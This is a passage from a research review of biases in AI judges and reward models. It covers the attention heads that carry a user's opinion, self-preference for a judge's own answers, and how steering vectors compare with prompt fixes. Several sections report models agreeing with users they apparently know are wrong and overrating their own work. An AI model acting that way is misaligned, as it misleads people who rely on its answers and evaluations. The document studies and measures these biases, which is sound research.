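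The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the others, one layer at a time. In the run with exchanged letters, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17, where Llama-3.1-8B retrieves its answer. In the run with an opinion, the patch began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the model retrieves its answer. The logit lens does not detect this early stage, much as it lagged behind patching in judges.

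### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues traced this early signal to a few attention heads. They kept only questions on which the opinion had changed the model's answer, so agreement with the wrong opinion started at 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the opinion-free output of four heads reduced agreement to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where restoring ten heads left agreement at 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

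Another test, closer to a practical edit, removed a single head by setting its output to zero. This raised Llama's accuracy by up to 44 points when a wrong opinion was present, and lowered its accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points.

Eight of the ten heads with the largest effect were also in the top ten when the model gave free-form answers, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. The last result makes simple copying an unlikely explanation.

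The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers moved a head's output into an unrelated question, where the pointer had little to refer to, that output raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of a later, answer-retrieving head did.

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen these heads without creating them. Seven of the top ten were already in the base Llama-3.1-8B's top ten, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after tuning. The answer-retrieving heads hardly changed.

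This comes closer to a mechanism than any of the directions found in reward models, because it describes an order of events and components with different functions. As a fix, it may face the same difficulty as the edit by Fein and colleagues, because a head that carries information about which answer the user prefers presumably does so whether or not the user is right. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with no user opinion and with a wrong one, but not with a correct one on questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

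### Heads that resist agreement

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Setting 13 attention heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%.

Pandey instead ranked heads by how much their output differed between prompts with wrong opinions and prompts with correct ones, and separately by how much it differed between false and true statements. Across twelve models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads. Pandey argues that these heads detect false claims, and that sycophantic models detect the user's error but agree anyway.

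Chen and colleagues object that comparing wrong opinions with correct ones finds heads that track whether the opinion is true, not heads that carry the opinion. If so, the two results are compatible, because removing heads that carry the user's answer would reduce agreement, while removing heads that detect a false answer and suppress agreement would increase it. Both studies included Gemma-2-9B, so comparing the heads each found in that model would be an easy way to check this.

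The evidence that the truth-tracking heads affect only deference is uneven. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at judging statements stayed about the same (69% before the heads were removed, 70% after), which fits the claim. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50%, but guessing would give the same score on true-or-false questions, so the test could not reveal a loss of accuracy. In the largest models, removing the heads no longer reliably changed behaviour, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

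Training can reduce sycophancy without removing these heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false claims 39% of the time, compared with 3.5% for its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, but the overlap between the two rankings fell only from 57 of 72 heads to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. A judge that passes a behavioural test for sycophancy may therefore still be easy to make sycophantic again.

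On matters of opinion, where no answer was factually correct, many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Removing these heads had small and inconsistent effects. This difference matters for judging because many open-ended answers have no factual error to detect.

### Doubt without an alternative

Users can also apply pressure without naming an answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B then switched to a wrong answer 40.7% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%.

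Linear probes could tell from the activations whether the model would give in or had given in. In Gemma's residual stream they reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the directions they found there had almost no effect. Steering selected attention heads worked better:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B switches | Llama-3.2-3B switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
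| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The residual-stream edit in Llama looks no better than noise when compared with the random control, though its result alone would suggest a modest success. The head edit did less well on new data. On MMLU, it reduced switching in Llama from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as the instruction did (58.3%).

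With the heads steered, the models still corrected some wrong first answers. The reported rates imply that these corrections rose from about 12% to 18% of all questions in Gemma and fell from 12% to 11% in Llama. This is a better trade-off than the one in reward models, but "are you sure?" gives the model no information about the correct answer, so there was less useful agreement to lose.

Chen and colleagues found that expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", works through largely different attention heads than a stated opinion, such as "I think it's B." Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. An edit that protects a model from stated opinions may therefore do little against expressed doubt.

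### Testing whether judges use the same heads

There are good reasons to doubt that these circuits transfer to judging. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they evaluated both answers side by side. Phrasing may matter too. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less with opinions introduced by "they believe" than by "I believe", and a judge usually reads the user's opinion as part of someone else's conversation.

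Claims of expertise made almost no difference to the answering models, at most 4.4 points in any one model. But *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports that authority cues shift the verdicts of judges that assess code.

A direct test would use one model in both roles. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which a model first evaluates a post independently and then replies to the same text as a message from the user. For judges, the experiment could go as follows:

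1. Have Llama-3.1-8B answer a set of questions with and without a wrong opinion, and find the heads that carry the opinion.
2. Have the same model judge a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, in both orders. Keep the pairs it judges correctly both times.
3. Add the user's wrong opinion to the question and see which verdicts change.
4. Restore the opinion-free output of the heads from step 1, and compare the effect with that of random heads from the same layers.
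5. Repeat the edit with a user who is right about a question that the judge gets wrong.

The comparisons by Chen and colleagues give a rough scale for interpreting the overlap. If about eight of the top ten heads are the same in both roles, judging is probably just another format for the same mechanism. If only about four are the same, the two roles differ about as much as a stated opinion differs from an "are you sure?" prompt.

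The patch should cover the tokens of the two answers as well as the last token. An answering model has only the user's opinion to compare with its own knowledge, but a judge is also given an answer that matches the opinion. Since that answer comes after the user's message, the judge could detect the match at that answer's tokens, before the last token.

Reward models allow a quicker test. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both derive from Llama-3.1-8B, so a researcher could restore or remove the same numbered heads in them. If the reward models then sided with mistaken users less often, but still sided with correct users on questions the models could answer, that would suggest that the edit at the final layer failed because it came too late, not because the bias was too complex to remove.

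## Self-preference

Some judges still favour their own answers after Roytburg and colleagues correct for uncertainty. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the remaining bias. The judge may recognise its own writing, it may favour text it finds familiar, or it may repeat the mistake that led it to write the answer.

Whether an internal edit can remove self-preference depends on its cause. If a judge represents "I wrote this" separately from quality, a developer might be able to remove the representation of authorship and keep that of quality. If the judge simply misclassifies a wrong answer as right, there may be no representation of authorship to remove, and the developer needs a more capable judge.

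### What each explanation predicts

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued for recognition as an explanation of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). As Chae and colleagues describe the result, a model's ability to recognise its own text was linearly correlated with the strength of its self-preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued for familiarity in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$,

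$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and one that gives every token 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. A model's perplexity on its own text is usually low because it generates text by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability. If this familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should score equally predictable text from other sources just as highly.

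The third explanation is that a model's factual errors affect both its answers and its grading, regardless of an answer's style or author. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and later mark that answer correct. Awuni and colleagues cite a finding that judges favour functionally similar models, which would follow if similar models make the same mistakes.

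The table shows what should happen to a judge's preference if only one of these mechanisms is at work.

| Test | Recognition | Familiarity | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare texts of equal perplexity | Persists | Disappears | Persists |
| Reword the judge's answer, keeping its claims | Weakens | Weakens if the new wording is less predictable | Unchanged |
| Have another model give the same wrong answer | Not favoured | Favoured only if predictable | Favoured equally |
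| Tell the judge that it wrote another model's text | Favoured | No effect | No effect |

In experiments with authorship labels, judges score text higher when it is labeled as their own, whoever wrote it, so attributing a text to itself is enough to change a judge's score. It is less clear whether judges make this attribution without a label.

### Recognising text without a label

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that LLMs recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Every model then read all the texts and said whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

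When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Only four or five of them ever named themselves. At least 94% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was always right about its own texts without having to recognise them.

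These tests depend on a model's tendency to claim text as its own as well as its ability to recognise it. GPT-5 cited uncertainty as a reason to answer "no". A model could therefore contain information about authorship that its answers don't show.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides good evidence of such information. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Each of five large chat models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same prompts. Llama-3.1-70B showed this gap even when its text appeared in the user's message, where a judge normally finds the answers it assesses. The gap was almost absent in the base version of Llama, before chat training, and in chat models of about 2 billion parameters.

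Part of the cause seems to be an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Steering Llama's activations towards "surprising" raised the entropy of its next-token predictions, and steering them the opposite way lowered it. This resembles the familiarity account, since surprising tokens raise perplexity. But G. and Lindsey measured the model's confidence about the next token, not how it rated the text, and lower entropy need not lead to a higher score.

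They also found that Llama could explicitly report when someone else had written the start of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is", it said the opening wasn't its own. It stopped saying so when they replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis. Patching only the part that lay in the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect, while patching the rest reproduced the full effect. Explicit and implicit recognition therefore use different mechanisms, at least in this task.

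G. and Lindsey suggest that this may resolve a conflict in earlier work. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that perplexity poorly predicted whether the model would claim to have written a text. They found instead that they could make the claim more or less likely by pushing the model's activations one way or the other along a direction in the residual stream.

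Perplexity could still affect a judge's preferences by the implicit route even if it has little to do with the judge's claims of authorship. However, the haggis test worked by comparing an answer with what the model had been planning to write, and a judge reading two finished answers has no plan to compare them with. A more direct test would add Ackerman and Panickssery's direction to the tokens of a rival's answer while the model is judging. If recognition drives self-preference, the judge should start to favour the rival.

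### Self-preference at similar perplexity

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared recognition and familiarity in the same judges. Twelve models checked answers against yes-or-no criteria. A program could determine the correct verdict for two of the three benchmarks, because IFEval has instructions such as "no commas" and LiveCodeBench has tests that code passes or fails.

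One study measured how often a judge marked criteria as met when the answer had actually failed them. It divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the failed tests on its own code and 1.9% on other models' code, a ratio of about 20. Part of this gap exists because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot. When GPT-5 was compared only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests that both models' code failed, the ratio was 5.45.

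A test of familiarity sorted the answers by perplexity for each of nine open-weight judges. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical answers (from HealthBench, where the reference verdicts came from a panel of models) and 0.94 for IFEval. The code result is evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation, but the matching is coarse, so a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable results.

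The judges also labeled each answer as their own or not. Among the answers they had written, the ratios differed more clearly between those they recognized and those they didn't, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Claimed as own | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The IFEval difference is within the margin of error. The coding difference is large, but it doesn't show that recognition caused the higher marks. A judge may identify code as its own because it finds nothing wrong with it, and for the same reason it would mark failed tests as passed.

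The split could also come from differences between judges, since the figures pool all nine. Qwen3-235B almost never claimed a text as its own in the tests by Bai and colleagues, and it had the lowest self-preference ratio of the nine on LiveCodeBench (0.83). If it claimed texts as rarely here, its answers would mostly fall in the second column and lower that column's ratio. Separate figures for each judge would show how much this matters. It would also help to know whether judges overrate other models' answers that they wrongly claim as their own.

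Some of the results are better explained by shared errors than by judges recognising their own work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 6.0 times as likely to overlook failures in its own code as in unrelated models' code, but 8.9 times as likely to overlook failures in GPT-5's. A judge that favoured only what it recognised as its own shouldn't favour a related model's code even more. The largest judges from five different families also tended to mark the same failed tests as passed, even on tests that every model's code had failed. Self-preference on code was strongest for a judge's longest answers (5.32, against 0.90 for its shortest), where mistakes are presumably easier to miss.

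### Disguising the author

A different approach is to alter the answers so that the judge can't recognize its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. Each model then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The important cases are those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

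In these cases, judges that preferred their own answer also tended to identify it as their own when asked separately (the correlation was 0.63). But a judge can identify its answer without recognising its writing, by picking the option that it would choose now. If it makes the same error when judging as it did when answering, that error would produce both the preference and the apparent recognition.

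Mahbub and Feng next replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges identified their own answers less often and chose the right answer more often. The same edits had a smaller effect when the judges compared two other models' answers, and human raters found the edited explanations as good as the originals, so lower quality can't explain most of the change. Wording affects the judges' choices, but the test can't separate recognition from familiarity, because a synonym the model wouldn't have chosen makes the text harder to recognise and also raises its perplexity.

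Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the main cause, self-preference should have fallen further. Instead it rose, as did the judges' ability to identify their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that without stylistic differences, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. This is the best evidence that shared errors cause self-preference. However, a judge might also weaken an argument it disagrees with when paraphrasing it, and the only quality checks they describe are for the synonym swaps.

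Another experiment tested whether style or belief has more influence. Each judge chose between its own wrong option, paired with the competitor's explanation, and the competitor's correct option, paired with an explanation the judge had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, and the two weaker ones less likely. Style seems to outweigh belief in the stronger models, unless better explanations persuaded them.

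In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test, models chose story ingredients from a list, which left almost no room for style, and self-preference wasn't significant after controls. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had a distinct pattern of choices and its own should have been most familiar to it. The result also counts against a simple version of the shared-beliefs explanation, because a judge should favour ingredients it would choose itself. Neither argument is decisive, since choices from a short list contain little that could be familiar, and none of them is a wrong answer that a judge could agree with.

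On questions with right answers, much of the self-preference probably comes from errors the judge shares with the answers it grades, and wording adds to it. Nobody has yet shown whether wording has this effect because the judge recognizes its own text or because the text is familiar to it.

### Reward models and other models' writing

Familiarity should also affect reward models. If a reward model retains its base model's information about how predictable a text is, it might give higher rewards to text the base model was likely to generate.

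Fein and colleagues tested for something close to this. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models. Let $s_m$ be the average log-probability per byte that model $m$ gives to an answer. They subtract the median for the other nine models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}(s_p)$$

A high value means the answer is unusually predictable to model $m$ in particular, and so presumably resembles $m$'s writing. They correlated this value with the rewards from five reward models. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged about 0.1, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives the correlation for each reward model's own base model and for Qwen2.5-7B.

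| Reward model | Its own base model | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.18 |

All five reward models most favoured text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's writing. None was built from that model, so familiarity with the base model's own style doesn't easily explain the preference. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour particular styles from their training data. The correlation pools answers to different questions and doesn't control for quality, so answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's might also just be better or respond to easier prompts.

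The result doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text in general. Subtracting the median removes the predictability common to all the models, which may be most of what perplexity measures. Reward-model training also changes the base model, so the base model's probabilities are only a rough guide to which text is familiar to the finished reward model.

Fein and colleagues class this sensitivity to style as too complex for a linear edit, but their classifier results suggest otherwise. Style classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing a single direction lowered this to 0.54 or less in four of the five models. For length, which they class as simple, the AUROC after the same step was 0.51 to 0.77.

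### Steering a judge away from its own answers

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to edit self-preference inside a prompted judge. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Llama judged which summary of each article was better. Llama saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its verdict changed.

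For gold labels, they took a majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This gave three groups of pairs:

- Unjustified self-choices, where Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose GPT-3.5's.
- Justified self-choices, where both chose Llama's.
- Agreements, where both chose GPT-3.5's.

They made one steering vector from the difference in means between unbiased and biased cases. They made another by optimisation, adjusting a vector at layer 14 until it made the desired answer $Y_+$ likely and the undesired answer $Y_-$ unlikely. For a prompt $X$ and a vector $v$, the loss is

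$$-\log P(Y_+ \mid X; v) - \log\big(1 - P(Y_- \mid X; v)\big)$$

They built both kinds for two versions of the task, one that hid who had written each summary and one that labelled the judge's own. The prompt in the labelled version told Llama to consider its own writing preferences, so that version wasn't a neutral test.

The table gives the share of verdicts that changed in each group. An ideal edit would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

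| Intervention | Unjustified self-choices | Justified self-choices | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100%? | 88%? |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Difference in means, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference in means, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The question marks are not in the original. Taken literally, the figures mean that the warning changed none of the unjustified self-choices but reversed all of the justified ones and most of the agreements. The figures for justified self-choices and agreements are more likely the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, in which case the warning did almost nothing. The appendix gives the wording of the warning but no figures that would settle this. The last row may have the same problem, since a weak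 vector that changed 23% of the unjustified choices could plausibly have left 78% and 83% of the verdicts in the other two groups unchanged.

### Removing a bias or choosing the other answer

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified self-choices, but that figure has to be compared with the one for justified self-choices. With the difference-in-means vector and labelled authors, Llama switched to GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the cases where the panel preferred that summary and in 93% of the cases where it didn't. A judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, which is much closer to this result than the ideal edit is.

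This is unsurprising given how the researchers built the vectors. They trained the optimised vector only on cases where the panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary, so the desired answer was never Llama's own summary. The difference-in-means vector probably has a similar flaw. Llama chooses its own summary in every biased case, so unless the unbiased cases include many where it was right to do so, the vector also represents whose summary Llama chose. Fine-tuning used examples from all three groups, which may be why it did so much less damage.

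The vectors might simply favour a particular answer, such as "2" or "Other", rather than represent "the other summary". In all three worked examples in the appendix, Llama's own summary comes first. If the steered tests also used that order, a vector that made the token "2" more likely would reverse nearly all the self-choices and few of the agreements. The printed prompt for the labelled version asks for "Mine" or "Other", so a vector that favoured the word "Other" would do the same. Barzdukas and colleagues report that order effects interfered with their signal, particularly for the difference in means.

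The optimised vector with hidden authors doesn't fit this pattern, because it reversed about half of the verdicts in both groups where Llama had been right, including the group where Llama had correctly chosen GPT-3.5's summary. Random guessing would have the same effect. Barzdukas and colleagues infer from the side effects that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. That may be true, but vectors that encode the wrong thing would produce side effects even if self-preference had a single direction.

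The gold labels also have the least human support for unjustified self-choices, where they matter most. People who checked the panel's choices agreed with only 43.8% of them in this group, compared with 84.7% for justified self-choices and 90.5% for agreements. Each pair has two summaries, so unless people declared ties, they sided with Llama in the other 56.2%. Reversing a random 97% of Llama's verdicts in this group would lower its agreement with people from about 56% to 44%. The check covered only 283 pairs across all three groups, so the human preference for Llama's summaries may be chance, but the check doesn't support calling those choices unjustified.

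A better test of the vectors would use pairs of summaries by two models other than Llama, which Mahbub and Feng used as a control for their synonym swaps. Llama has no summary of its own to favour in such a pair, so an edit that removed only self-preference would not change its verdicts. Showing the pairs in both orders would reveal whether a vector pushes Llama towards answering "2".

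## Comparing internal edits with prompt-based fixes

In the self-preference experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, steering reversed 97% of a judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, fine-tuning reversed 49%, and a warning in the prompt apparently reversed none. These results favour internal edits, but the researchers optimised one of their vectors and seem to have tried only one warning. The vectors also reversed many correct choices.

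### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a prompt and an internal edit should meet five conditions:

1. Both fixes run on the same judge and the same pairs.
2. Both have the same labelled examples and a way to use them.
3. The researcher tunes both on data separate from the test pairs, trying several wordings as well as several layers and strengths.
4. The result counts the correct verdicts that a fix spoils as well as the wrong ones it repairs.
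5. The report gives the number of model calls per verdict.

The fourth condition matters most for a judge that is usually right. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share $w$ of pairs, and a fix repairs a share $r$ of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. If there are no ties,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = w r - (1 - w) d$$

If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, a vector that corrects 97% of the errors but reverses 25% of the correct verdicts lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A warning that corrects only 30% of the errors but reverses just 1% of the correct verdicts raises accuracy by 5.2 points.

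No published study of judges appears to meet all five conditions. Xu and colleagues used about 100 forward passes to tune the steering strength for each combination of layer, direction and cue, but they compared steering to rewriting the answer, not to a debiasing prompt. They also tried asking judges for strict scoring, for reasoning, or for both, but neither request warns judges about the cues. With these prompts, judges still penalised unfavourable cues more than they rewarded favourable ones.

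Two studies outside judging have similar problems. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models confuse a believable conclusion with a valid one. On a bias-penalised accuracy measure for English questions, steering scored 95.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 98.3 for Gemma-2-9B. Fine-tuning scored 98.6 and 98.8, and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning scored 81.7 and 69.9. That prompt is a weak baseline, though, because a request for reasoning may not include an instruction to ignore believability. Strong steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions.

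*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), a study of bias in clinical classification, has a better set of prompts, including instructions to rely only on clinical findings and to stay objective. But it chose the settings for its two existing steering baselines on the test data, which gives them an advantage over the prompts.

In the work on user doubt by Genadi and colleagues, an instruction to stay truthful worked about as well on new questions as steering attention heads, although the models were answering questions, not acting as judges.

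### Nine prompting strategies

Soumik ran the broadest test of prompts, comparing nine strategies, including a plain prompt. The other eight are a rubric with five criteria, a request for reasoning, order swapping, a majority vote over three calls to the same model, a panel of different models, a reference answer, and two combinations. The cheaper combination puts the rubric and the request for reasoning into one prompt, runs it with the answers in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

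The table shows the percentage of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the human label.

| Judge | Plain prompt (1 call) | Rubric (1 call) | Reasoning (1 call) | Order swap (2 calls) | Combination (2 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
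| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |

The combination gained 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Flash, for different reasons. Claude gained about 7 points from the request for reasoning alone and less than 1 from the extra call. Flash gained 4.7 from the extra call and 2.0 from either change of wording. We can't fully separate the effects because Soumik didn't report results for the merged prompt with a single call. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no strategy made a clear difference.

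Some of the benefit of order swapping comes from the way the test scores ties. Humans called 24% of these pairs ties, but with the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called only 3% or 4% ties. Swapping mostly turns decided verdicts into ties, so it gains points wherever the humans also saw a tie. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always better and a tie counts as wrong, swapping lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Asking for reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same pairs from 74.0% to 87.0%.

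Higher agreement with humans didn't always mean less bias. The combination that most improved Claude's agreement left its markdown score at +0.73, slightly above the plain prompt's +0.68, while asking only for reasoning lowered it to +0.49. Asking for reasoning also moved the padding score from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length and now favoured longer answers.

Zarei and colleagues also show how ties affect the results, using judges that compared summaries on four separate criteria. With GPT-4o-mini and the article placed last, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 82.2% of comparisons. Offering an "Equal" option reduced this rate to 61.1%, having the judge write notes on each summary first reduced it to 63.2%, and doing both reduced it to 36.4%. Across all eight settings, the two changes together cut the rate by 44% to 65%.

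Those reductions are measured from a high baseline, because judging by separate criteria had increased disagreement in most settings. With a plain forced choice, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in the two orders had disagreed on only 45.9% of pairs. The full protocol still improved on that simpler prompt in seven of the eight settings. But it produced a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because judges often answered "Equal" both times. Ties are reasonable for near-identical summaries, but they give a developer little information for ranking models. Without human labels, the study can't show whether those ties were right.

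### Warnings and self-critique

None of Soumik's main strategies names the bias, but Yin and colleagues tested two that do. One adds a warning about the bias to the original prompt. The other has the judge give a verdict, critique it for the named bias, and then reconsider. The table gives results for Gemma 4 26B, which had the most room to improve.

| Cue | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
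|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Positive or negative tone | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Answer order (consistency) | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Majority opinion | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Confident wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was order consistency in gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. In all three judges, self-critique worked better than the warning on length and formatting but worse on fabricated authority.

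The warning may work better than self-critique for authority bias because it comes before the judge has a verdict to defend. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors with the plain prompt, of which the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. When Claude reviewed its verdict, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

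Naming the bias helps in some cases. On the length test, Claude's accuracy was 94.0% with the plain prompt, 94.8% with a general critique for "any systematic bias", and 98.6% with a critique that named length. For answer order, the general critique did as well as the specific one.

These are the best results for prompts on strong recent judges, but they don't fully meet the fourth condition. In the tests of authority, confidence and formatting, the cue always accompanied the wrong answer. A judge that responded to the warning by distrusting every citation would score well but reject good answers that cite real sources. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the right answer has the citation would reveal this problem.

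### Writing down the evidence first

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared three prompts on five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their tests used pairs of summaries that one model had written to say the same thing in different words. They then padded one summary or made it more assertive, and measured how much more often the judge chose it.

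The plain prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured-reasoning prompt tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference (PBP), has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria, quoting the passage that supports each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only them, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
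3. The scores are added with equal weights, and the summary with the higher total wins.

The table gives the range across the five judges, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Shift towards the assertive summary | Shift towards the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Structured reasoning | 8 to 14 | 9 to 14 |
| PBP | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

PBP nearly removed the effect of both cues on the judge, while structured reasoning increased it. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency can lead the judge to reward an assertive tone.

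However, the structured prompt may not be a fair test of reasoning, because its output format, as printed, puts the verdict before the explanation. The increase may come from naming the criteria rather than from reasoning about them. The order could also explain why Soumik found that asking for reasoning before the verdict often helped.

PBP's low figures are partly due to ties. Before any rewriting, it declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs, and rewriting can't move a judge that always declares a tie. Ties can't be the whole explanation, because structured reasoning also produced them on 71% to 84% of pairs, yet rewriting moved its judges the most. Pairs in which neither summary is better also can't show whether PBP would still identify a better summary when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not measure the protocol's cost.

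### Giving every method the same labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram come closest to a controlled comparison between prompts and a method that uses activations. They tested six judges on four benchmarks and allowed each method the same 256 human labels. The methods included self-consistency, which takes the majority verdict of five calls, and a "calibrated" prompt, which tells the judge to ignore length and position.

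| Method | Calls per pair | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 1 | 56.8% |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 58.1% |
| Average over both orders | 2 | 60.0% |
| Calibrated prompt | 1 | 61.7% |
| Probe on the activations | 2 | 68.2% |

Repeated calls helped little because each call repeats the same systematic preference. The calibrated prompt did better with a single call. The probe did best overall, but its whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat the other methods by 17 to 21 points. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it did 1 to 5 points worse.

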